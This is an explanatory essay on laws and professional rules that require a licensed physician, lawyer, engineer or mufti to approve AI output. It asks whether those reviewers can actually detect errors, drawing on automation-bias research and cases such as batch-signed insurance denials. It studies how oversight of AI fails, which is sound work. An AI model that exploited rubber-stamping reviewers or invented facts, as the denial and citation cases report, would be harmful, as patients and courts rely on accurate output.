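# Licensed professionals as overseers of AI: who is qualified to check the machine?

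## What does it mean to make a licensed professional the overseer of an AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having a person check what an AI system produces before or while it takes effect. In medicine, law, engineering and some religious traditions, rule-makers often specify who that person must be. An AI may write the draft, but a physician must approve the diagnosis, a lawyer the court filing, an engineer the drawing, and a qualified scholar the religious ruling. The central question about such rules is whether the person entitled to approve a decision can also detect a mistake in it.

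### A denial and the person who signs it

In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must now get advance approval for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections into the spine. Private technology companies use AI to help handle the requests. A clinic uploads the patient's records, the software compares them with Medicare's coverage criteria, and a request that plainly meets the criteria is approved quickly. A refusal takes longer. The *WISeR Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires an "appropriately licensed" clinician or clinical reviewer to confirm first that the request does not meet the criteria.

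*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) describes one such request, which James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, submitted for a spinal procedure. His notes said four times that the patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. Doctors in the pilot suspect that the software garbles or invents such details. The companies respond that humans make the final decisions, and the chief executive of the company that handles Oklahoma's requests told KFF Health News that he had heard of no such errors. A licensed reviewer was supposed to confirm that the request failed Medicare's criteria. That reviewer either confirmed a denial based on the software's mistake, as the doctors suspect, or made the mistake unaided. The effect on the patient is the same in both cases, and Webb has no way to tell which one occurred.

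The reviewer in this story is an overseer, a person who is responsible for checking an AI's output and can change it, reject it or stop the system. The reviewer qualifies for the post through a credential, meaning formal recognition of a person's qualification, such as a degree, a board certificate, a license or an ordination. A license is a credential that the law requires for certain work and that the authority granting it can take away. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which the overseer adopts the AI's output as a decision. Medicare requires sign-off, and several states also have laws under which a licensed physician must make the final denial, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025).

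### What a license does

A license does four separate jobs, and a legislator who writes one into a rule about AI gets all four together.

It screens for competence at entry. Nobody may practice medicine without finishing medical school, training under supervision and passing examinations.

A licensed professional who oversees an AI is personally answerable for the decisions they sign. For example, a licensing board can suspend a physician, and a patient can sue one.

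A license also gives a decision standing with the public. People accept decisions from a doctor that they would resent from a clerk or a computer. On the website of Warren County, NJ, an FAQ about WISeR includes a question about how the companies will be held accountable. The answer begins by assuring readers that any recommendation against coverage will come from an "appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine." This is reassuring, but it doesn't tell readers how well the clinician will decide.

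Finally, a license restricts who may sell the service. This keeps out quacks, but it also protects the income of people who already have licenses. Whether it raises quality is an empirical question. A rule that a physician must sign every AI denial also guarantees work for physicians.

Only the screening bears directly on catching errors. If a state handed out medical licenses by lottery, the winners would still be accountable, because a board could revoke their licenses and patients could sue them. They would still have the exclusive right to sign, and the public would trust them until it learned of the lottery. But they would catch no more of an AI's medical mistakes than randomly chosen members of the public.

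The risk of losing a license may also make an overseer look harder for errors, but this effect is not very dependable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and tried to make some of them feel more accountable. This had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported that they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and the reason may be that careful people feel accountable. In any case, looking harder helps only if the overseer can recognize the error.

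So the weight falls on the screening, and the screening was built for another purpose. Entry examinations test whether a candidate can do the work. A medical candidate reads about a patient and picks the diagnosis or the next step; a law candidate analyzes a set of facts; an engineering candidate calculates. An overseer of an AI starts from the other end, with a finished answer that reads well and is usually right, and has to notice the occasional one that is wrong, possibly after hundreds that were fine. The two abilities surely overlap. Someone who could not diagnose a condition is badly placed to judge a diagnosis of it. But they can also come apart, and Webb's case shows how. To see that the record contradicted the denial, a reviewer needed only to read four entries, and a patient clerk could have managed it. To judge whether numbness should rule out the procedure in the first place,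 a reviewer would need medical training. A license is some evidence of the training and very little evidence of the patience. (What else an overseer needs, and how to put numbers on it, is a subject in itself.)

It helps to distinguish standing to decide from ability to detect, which a sign-off rule treats as one thing. Standing to decide is the recognized right to make a decision and answer for it. A law or a community confers it, and a person either has it or does not. Ability to detect means being able to tell a wrong output from a right one. It comes in degrees and varies with the kind of error, and no statute can confer it.

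Both standing and detection have come up in the dispute over WISeR. On standing, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. Two months earlier, CMS had complained to the contractor for Washington state that some of its decision letters were empty or unfinished, and that its pattern of denials cast doubt on whether it was following the program's guidance. This complaint is closer to a worry about detection, and it arose when clinician review was already required. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports both episodes and rightly adds that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

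### Why outsiders go by credentials

If a license says so little about the ability to catch a machine's errors, why does everyone reach for one? The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson faced with two experts who contradict each other can have good reason to believe one over the other. An expert, on his definition, has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. The layperson has neither, and so cannot check the experts' answers against her own. He lists five kinds of evidence that remain open to her:

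- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", that is, other experts' judgments of how expert these two are, credentials included
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

A patient who gets a denial letter has to decide whether to believe her own doctor or the insurer's. The letter may contain little argument, and further opinions cost money. She may be able to find out what interests each side has, and in WISeR they are not hard to see. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim, though Hanson notes that they forfeit their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But a financial interest on one side does not show that the denial is wrong, and her own doctor is paid for the procedure.

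Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. They work because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but everyone in Santa Fe will know when the day comes. A forecaster who is repeatedly right shows her expertise to people who have none. Many medical judgments can be tested in the same way, since the patient either recovers or doesn't. The decision to deny a request usually can't be, because if the procedure never takes place, nobody sees what it would have done. The reviewer who refused it therefore builds up no record, good or bad, that an outsider could assess.

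On Goldman's account, a credential is a report from people established in a field that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they regard as fundamental. It has value as evidence because it can be traced back, if indirectly, to a track record. If certain people have proved themselves, and they train and certify others, those others plausibly have much the same knowledge. This seems a good argument for trusting a physician's diagnosis, but a weaker one for trusting a physician's check of an AI, because the track record behind the credential is in treating patients. Physicians who qualified before such software existed cannot have passed on a proven skill at checking it.

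*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, recommends giving up his project, arguing that it will not reliably lead laypeople to better justified judgments. If that is correct, the problem is worse for sign-off rules, because they depend on outsiders being able to pick the right people.

Goldman has a further argument that applies to sign-off almost without alteration, although he was writing about gurus and their followers. When does a second opinion add anything to a first? Let H be the claim that a request deserves denial, X the AI's recommendation to deny it, and Y the physician's signature on the denial. The recommendation alone supports H to the extent that the AI is likelier to make it when H is true than when H is false, which is the ratio P(X | H) / P(X | not-H). The signature multiplies that ratio by another:

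P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

If the physician is just as likely to sign the AI's wrong denials as its right ones, the second ratio equals one and the signature adds no evidence that a denial is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The term fits a physician who signs 80 percent of the right denials and 80 percent of the wrong ones, just as it fits one who signs them all.

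ProPublica's reporting on the insurer Cigna describes something close to an extreme case. It found that over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening a file. One signed denial was for a $350 vitamin D test that had already confirmed a deficiency, and an outside doctor eventually ruled that the test had been justified. The Cigna Group replies that the system only matches codes, involves no algorithms or AI, and ensures that medical directors review the mismatches. Goldman's point hardly depends on whether the software counts as AI. If the former employees are right about the batches, the doctors' signatures added no information to what the software had supplied.

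The WISeR figures from Texas look much better. About 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the initial refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore reversed more than half of the refusals they saw, so they were certainly not rubber-stamping them. But approval rates can't show whether physicians reversed wrong refusals more often than right ones. A reviewer who reversed refusals at random, slightly more than half the time, would have produced the same numbers. The figures also cover only one state for a short period.

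### Automation bias

Even an overseer with all the relevant knowledge may fail to use it when a machine has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign makes what researchers call a commission error. A writer who sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing makes an omission error.

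In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, and all but one student followed at least one.

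Blind trust in the aid does not seem to explain this, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94. They knew it made mistakes and had the correct reading in front of them, but they followed the aid anyway. The group with the aid still did better over the whole set of events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the group without it. A machine can therefore improve the overall result while making the person who checks it worse at the cases where the machine is wrong and the person is needed.

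These were students earning course credit, and professionals might do better. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, gives some reason to doubt this, arguing from the psychological literature that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. But that claim is about biases in general, and how licensed professionals behave when working with an AI has to be tested on licensed professionals.

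Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that adding a second person to the task reduced neither. WISeR's safeguard addresses only commission errors. A clinician must review every denial, and so has a chance to resist bad advice, but the rule does not require the same review of approvals. If the software approves an injection that the patient does not need, it flags nothing, and the licensed reviewer, however skilled, may never see the file.

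## Which rules require a licensed person to approve AI output?

WISeR's requirement that a clinician confirm every denial is one of a growing number of such rules. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Lawyers and engineers have older rules, which their professional bodies now apply to AI. The wording of all these rules differs a good deal on who must review, when, what counts as a review, and whether the reviewer needs any skill with AI, although people often describe them all as keeping "a human in the loop".

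Some of these rules would apply even without new statutes. In California, only a licensed human may practice medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A physician may use AI as a tool, but the care must still meet the standard of care, which is what reasonably careful physicians would do in similar circumstances. Most of the recent statutes apply this principle in settings where patients can't easily tell who is deciding, mainly insurance.

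### Insurance denials

Insurers carry out "utilization review" when they decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, often before they agree to pay for it. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", may refuse or change a request on those grounds. California had a rule of this kind before it legislated on AI. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in effect since January 2025, added that software may not itself "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons of medical necessity. It also requires the professional to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

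California insurers must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, so a doctor in Webb's position could at least call and ask where the numbness came from.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 2026, has almost the same wording on what a reviewer must consider. Insurers there must list the reviewer's credentials, board certifications and specialties in the denial notice. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), the sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm". Her argument is about who has the standing to deny care. An oath may be a good reason to trust a reviewer's intentions, but it does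 not help them notice that the software has misread a chart. The statute also allows any licensed health professional, not just a physician, to issue a denial within their scope of practice.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 1, 2026, does not mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer can issue it. The director must reach an independent medical judgment and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from "any other source," which the National Law Review reads as covering recommendations from AI. The director must hold an active, unrestricted medical license, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives.

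California's reviewer has to work from the patient's record, while Arizona's reviews a denial that a person or a system has already proposed. Independent judgment presumably requires the Arizona director to open the record as well, but the act does not state this explicitly. Skitka's flight experiment also gives reason to doubt how independently a person can judge once a recommendation is on the screen.

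Georgia requires less of the clinician. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, which some summaries number 544, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars AI from issuing a denial until a human reviewer "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates". A clinical peer is, roughly, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the one who ordered the treatment. The software may not supersede the peer's judgment, but the act does not specify how much the peer must do. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, describe the law as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval". That is stronger than the act's wording, because a person can participate in a review without approving its result.

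Texas has the strictest wording on automated denials, but its wording on human reviewers is the weakest. Under SB 815, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, a company that reviews requests may not use an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The act doesn't say who must make the determination instead. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have required a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty to make it whenever a physician had ordered the treatment. The draft would also have barred software from suggesting or recommending a denial, but the final act omits that ban. The act doesn't settle whether software may still recommend a denial that a person then makes. An insurer could argue that it may, because the ban was removed, while a patient could reply that a physician who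 follows the recommendation has let the software make the decision "partly".

In most other states, the important word is "solely" or "sole". The overview by Silverboard and colleagues fairly summarizes the common principle that an insurer may use AI but may not rely on it as the only basis for denying care. This is a very low bar, because a physician who glances at one page of the chart before signing has not relied solely on the software. In California and Washington, such a glance would probably fall short of the duty to consider the patient's history. Where the law bans only sole reliance, it is hard to say how cursory a review would have to be to break it.

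Utah's SB 319, due to take effect in January 2027, goes further. According to Silverboard and colleagues, it requires the professional to reach a judgment separate from the AI's recommendation.

The insurance laws mostly require review before a denial but not before an approval. Washington expressly permits algorithms to approve requests. This is sensible because a patient who gets an approval seldom needs protection from the insurer. But, as with WISeR, treatment that the software wrongly approves can go unreviewed.

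California and Washington both limit how long an insurer may take to decide a request, but neither sets a minimum time for the review. California allows five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. For electronic requests, Washington allows three calendar days, or one if the request is urgent. These limits protect patients from delay, but an insurer that receives more requests without adding physicians can meet them only by shortening each review.

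The laws of California, Washington, Arizona, Georgia and Texas do not require the reviewer to know anything about AI. California and Washington do require insurers to periodically review their software's performance, so somebody at the company should have an idea of its error rate. Neither law expressly requires the company to share that information with the physician who signs.

One Indiana provision departs from the usual pattern. Silverboard and colleagues report that health care providers there may not use AI to submit claims unless the provider "or a billing professional" reviews them. The legislature based the reviewer's qualifications partly on the task. Someone who codes claims all day may well be better at spotting a wrong code than the surgeon who did the operation.

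### Clinical care

A rule that a clinician must approve each AI output is harder to write for clinical care than for yes-or-no payment decisions, because AI in a clinic also generates risk scores, alerts, summaries and suggested diagnoses, sometimes many for the same patient in a day. The history of California's AB 1979 shows how such a rule can weaken.

The April 2026 version of California's AB 1979 would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output. A licensed professional would have had to exercise independent judgment "when reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The version that Newsom signed on September 30, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), instead requires a facility to "take reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed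 provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

A nurse who accepts every alert on a busy shift still retains the ability to reject one, as long as nobody has forbidden it, but retaining that ability is much less than using it. The act also bars facilities from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that requires a license. This looks like the stronger provision, but it does not specify how much a clinician must do before the AI is no longer performing the function independently.

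The dispute over the bill helps explain the change. An opposing coalition that included Kaiser Permanente, a hospital and insurance group, and Epic, a medical records company, argued that its members would have to redesign or disable existing tools and document "independent professional judgment" across their operations. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell which outputs would count as a clinical decision. That objection seems fair for a system that issues hundreds of alerts.

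The bill's sponsor, the California Nurses Association, objected to sign-off itself. It wanted clinicians to remain the ones who decide, and it rejected the "false promise of a human-in-the-loop model" in which the AI does the real decision-making and the clinician is left to supervise. The objection is serious, but it fits poorly with the bill's April text, under which a clinician would have been "reviewing and approving" decisions based on AI output. The Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that checking an AI's output is a substantively different mental task from writing a clinical note or giving medical advice, but neither version of the bill required any training in that task.

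Newsom vetoed SB 903, a stricter bill on mental health care, although it passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 in their final votes. The bill would have allowed AI to score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result (Azra Bihorac, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad and objected in particular to requiring direct approval of routine screening determinations. He also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with liability and with protection for clinicians who override an AI.

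Illinois requires a licensed professional to approve some AI output in therapy. The General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans, but only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". The act does not define review. Its definition of "licensed professional" includes social workers, professional counselors and music therapists but expressly excludes physicians, so a music therapist can give the required approval while a psychiatrist falls outside the definition. Legislators may have had a good reason for this, perhaps to leave physicians to their own licensing law, but the list can hardly be based on who would best detect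 a faulty treatment plan.

Professional associations backed several of these proposals. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) credits the association with introducing HB 2175. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the sponsors of SB 903. These associations' members see the risks firsthand but also stand to gain work, so their support is weak evidence that a license makes someone a good checker.

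### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft language for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". It addresses what a reviewer has to do, which the enacted laws mostly leave open.

Under the draft, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review is meaningful when a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" and does so before the patient receives it. The provider must also be free to change the output or reject it. Five practices do not count:

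- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output once the patient already has it
- making sure only that the software ran or that the paperwork is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand

Each item rules out a way for a clinician to be formally present without making a decision. The batch signing that former Cigna employees described would fail on the last item, whatever was in the files. Among the American health rules discussed here, only that item makes the conditions of the work part of the definition. A hospital could employ excellent physicians and still provide no meaningful review if it gave them 400 outputs to check in a morning. This will be hard to prove, because Nonalgorithmic's account mentions no number of outputs or minutes,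 and somebody will have to decide case by case when the workload is too heavy.

The definition also determines which systems may operate. An assistive system, such as one that drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider has reviewed the action. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe with no meaningful review at all. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which brings regular audits. The draft therefore allows AI to act without a clinician's approval, but does not let a company pretend that it has one. (Separate clauses deal with liability.)

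Hospitals would have to record in writing who may act on each tool's output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. They could not require clinicians to use a tool as a condition of employment, which should make it a little easier for a clinician to disagree with one. The definition does not require the reviewer to be able to detect the AI's errors, so an attentive physician with plenty of time would satisfy it even if she missed most of them.

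### Court filings

State courts adopt the rules that govern American lawyers, mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. In July 2024, the association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The advisory opinion adds no approval step, because lawyers are already responsible for the work. Under the opinion, lawyers may not rely solely on AI for tasks that require professional judgment, and they must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.

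Utah's draft excludes sampling, but the ethics committee accepts it in some circumstances. In the committee's example, a lawyer wants AI to summarize a large number of long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found the summaries accurate.

The committee's position has some merit. Testing a tool gives the lawyer an idea of its error rate, which someone who reads one output after another may never work out. But a small test can miss a high error rate. If the lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 14 percent, since a tool with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20. In a set of 1,000 contracts, that would mean about 140 wrong summaries. The method is reasonable where an occasional mistake is tolerable, but risky where one missed clause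 could ruin a deal.

Opinion 512 is also unusual in requiring lawyers to know something about AI. They need not be experts, but they must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do, or draw on the expertise of someone who does. They must also keep this knowledge up to date. The opinion does not prescribe a course or an exam.

Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct of nonlawyers who help them is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. It was written for people such as paralegals and investigators. Applying the supervision rules to AI, the committee expects a firm's managers to set clear policies on its use and supervising lawyers to see that lawyers and staff are trained. The comparison with a paralegal is useful but limited. A lawyer who has worked with a paralegal for a year knows roughly where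 her mistakes turn up and can ask her how sure she is. Both are harder with software that its developer may update overnight.

A lawyer's signature on a court filing has a more exact meaning than any of the approvals in the insurance laws. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a written motion to a federal court certifies that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation, and that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies even if a junior colleague or an AI wrote the draft, and courts have penalized lawyers who filed citations that an AI had invented.

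People who represent themselves in court make the same certification when they sign, although what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on who is making it. Rule 11 thus places the duty to check on whoever signs, licensed or not. The insurance laws require a licensed person but are often vague about what that person must check.

### Engineering drawings

A licensed engineer in the United States approves a drawing or report by sealing it with a stamp that carries the engineer's name and license number. The engineer must first have been in responsible charge of the work, which means having directly controlled and personally supervised it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control, or that deal with subjects in which they lack competence.

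Under the society's position statement on responsible charge, an engineer may not simply review documents after they are prepared; she must have been involved in the design. If this standard applies to AI as it does to people, she cannot properly seal a finished design from a machine, however carefully she checks it, unless she directed the design as it was developed. An insurer's physician, by contrast, can come in at the end, review the recommendation and the record, and sign.

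In Case 24-2, the society's Board of Ethical Review considered a licensed environmental engineer who used AI for a report on a contaminant and for a set of plans and specifications. He checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with professional sources. He gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not consider AI-assisted drafting unethical in itself, but it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It accepted his checking of the report but faulted him for putting the client's confidential information into the AI software without permission.

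The same licensed person oversaw both the report and the plans, but checked only the report adequately. The case leaves some doubt about the position statement, because the board seems to have accepted a thorough review of machine-written text. Perhaps the board regards reports as different from designs, or thinks that instructing the AI is enough involvement. The code requires competence in the technical field but does not separately require skill with AI.

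### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do, without naming a profession in its general rules on oversight. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, including ones that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services such as health care.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. According to the act's preamble,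 competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy.

These articles come closer to requiring that reviewers can detect errors than any of the American health statutes do. Their weakness is that the organization using the system decides who is competent, and the act sets no examination or minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch. A license at least shows that someone outside the organization once tested the reviewer, though perhaps not on this skill. Article 26 leaves other duties under EU and national law in place, so a hospital in Lyon still needs a licensed physician to practice medicine.

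Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Depending on the risk, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Under Utah's draft, that arrangement expressly does not count as meaningful review. The main exception in Article 14 is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

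Neither article applies yet. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must review | When | What counts as review | Skill with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before a denial or change | Considering the doctor's recommendation, history and circumstances | None |
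| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Before a denial | Individual review with independent judgment | None |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or other licensed professional | Before a denial | Much the same as in California | None |
| Georgia SB 444 (from January 2027) | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer | Before a denial | The peer "participates" | None |
| Texas SB 815 | Names no one | No review step; AI may not make a denial even "partly" | Not defined | None |
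| California AB 1979 (signed September 2026) | Licensed provider | Whenever AI informs care | Provider "retains the ability" to use judgment | None |
| Illinois therapy act | Licensed therapy professional, not a physician | Before use of an AI treatment plan | "Review and approval", undefined | None |
| Utah draft | Licensed provider | Before the output reaches the patient | Evaluating the specific output, with five practices excluded | None in the definition |
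| ABA Opinion 512 | Lawyer | Before relying on the output | Depends on tool and task; prior testing can reduce it | Reasonable understanding of the tool, or expert help |
| Federal Rule 11 | Whoever signs the filing | Before filing | Reasonable inquiry into law and facts | None |
| Engineering seal | Licensed engineer | Throughout the design | Direct control and personal supervision | None separately |
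| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Person with competence, training and authority | While the system is in use | Ability to understand, override and stop it | AI literacy, with no set test |

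## Why do religious authorities reserve rulings for qualified scholars?

The rules for physicians, lawyers and engineers seldom make clear whether the professional is there to find mistakes or to take responsibility for them. Muslim scholars who write about AI give both reasons for requiring a person. They explain the need for responsibility in more detail than most legislators do, which makes it easier to test the two reasons separately.

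### What makes someone a mufti

A fatwa is an answer to a question of Islamic law given by a qualified scholar, called a mufti. Someone might ask whether a particular mortgage is lawful, or whether an illness excuses them from fasting. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Iftā* (2006), a resolution by the council of jurists that serves the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, lists what a mufti needs. A mufti must know the Quran, the Prophet's example, the principles for interpreting them, and the points on which jurists agree and differ. A mufti must also understand people's customs and circumstances, consult experts where a question involves medicine or economics, and be able to derive a ruling from the original sources through independent reasoning, which jurists call ijtihad. The Academy also requires certain character traits, including piety, patience with difficult questions, and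 honesty about what one does not know.

Traditionally, a teacher recognized a student's learning with an ijaza, a personal authorization to teach a text or give fatwas. This fits Goldman's account of credentials quite well, since each holder can trace the authorization back through a chain of teachers. Many muftis today hold a government post instead. *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* (Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Malaysia, for example, each state's mufti department issues most fatwas after scholars deliberate together.

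### What Islamic bodies have decided about AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted in Doha in May of that year, makes AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions that include a lawful purpose, protection of private information and honest, transparent use. It does not mention fatwas or muftis. The restriction to scholars comes from the 2006 resolution, which tells people not to obtain fatwas from anyone who lacks the listed qualifications. That rule was presumably aimed at unqualified preachers, but its wording also excludes chatbots.

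Jordan's Iftaa Department, the state office for fatwas, has published more specific guidance on its website, in a researcher's article rather than a formal ruling. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026) allows a mufti to use AI to collect jurists' opinions, index evidence and search old fatwas. It requires the mufti to review all the output critically and to tell the questioner that a human reasoned out the answer. For major new questions, AI should only help the mufti understand the facts.

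Egypt's Grand Mufti announced a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence" at an international conference in 2025. Ayyad (2025), in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, says the charter is meant to govern the technology's use ethically, and reports that the conference sought to have AI assist scholars without replacing them. The closing statement, in Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), calls for "dual qualification", meaning that muftis should learn to work with AI as part of their religious training. The American insurance laws don't require similar training for physicians who review denials. But dual qualification is only a recommendation, and it includes no test for muftis to pass.

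Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot, by contrast, draws only on fatwas that scholars have already verified, and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them, according to *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). This should prevent the robot from inventing a ruling, but it could still choose the wrong one. In its 2006 resolution, the Academy warned that fatwas in the media mostly suit only the original questioner or someone in precisely the same position. If a scholar approves an answer for a healthy traveler and the robot gives it to a diabetic traveler a year later, the scholar has not considered the second traveler's case. The earlier approval would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft.

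### Catching errors and making a ruling valid

Mostafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to Egypt's Grand Mufti, argued on television in July 2026 that nobody should treat chatbots' answers as final, because specialists have not necessarily reviewed the data behind them. He compared religion with medicine, where people don't accept treatment from someone who isn't a doctor, according to Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026). Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, ruled against relying entirely on AI to interpret the Quran for a similar reason, the risk of conjecture and inaccuracy, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*.

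This can be called the argument from error. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI answers to religious questions are sometimes wrong.
2. A qualified scholar who checks such an answer is likely to notice when it is wrong.
3. Therefore a qualified scholar should check the answer before anyone relies on it.

Meerangani and colleagues link the duty to check to a verse of the Quran (49:6), which classical commentators read as a command to verify a report from an untrustworthy source before acting on it. On that reading, the duty depends on how trustworthy the source is. If AI became more reliable than the scholars, the argument would no longer support having scholars check AI, and it might even support the reverse.

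The argument from validity has different premises:

1. A fatwa is a ruling that a responsible person has reasoned out and will answer for before God.
2. An AI is not a responsible person.
3. Therefore nothing an AI produces is a fatwa, even if every word of it is correct.

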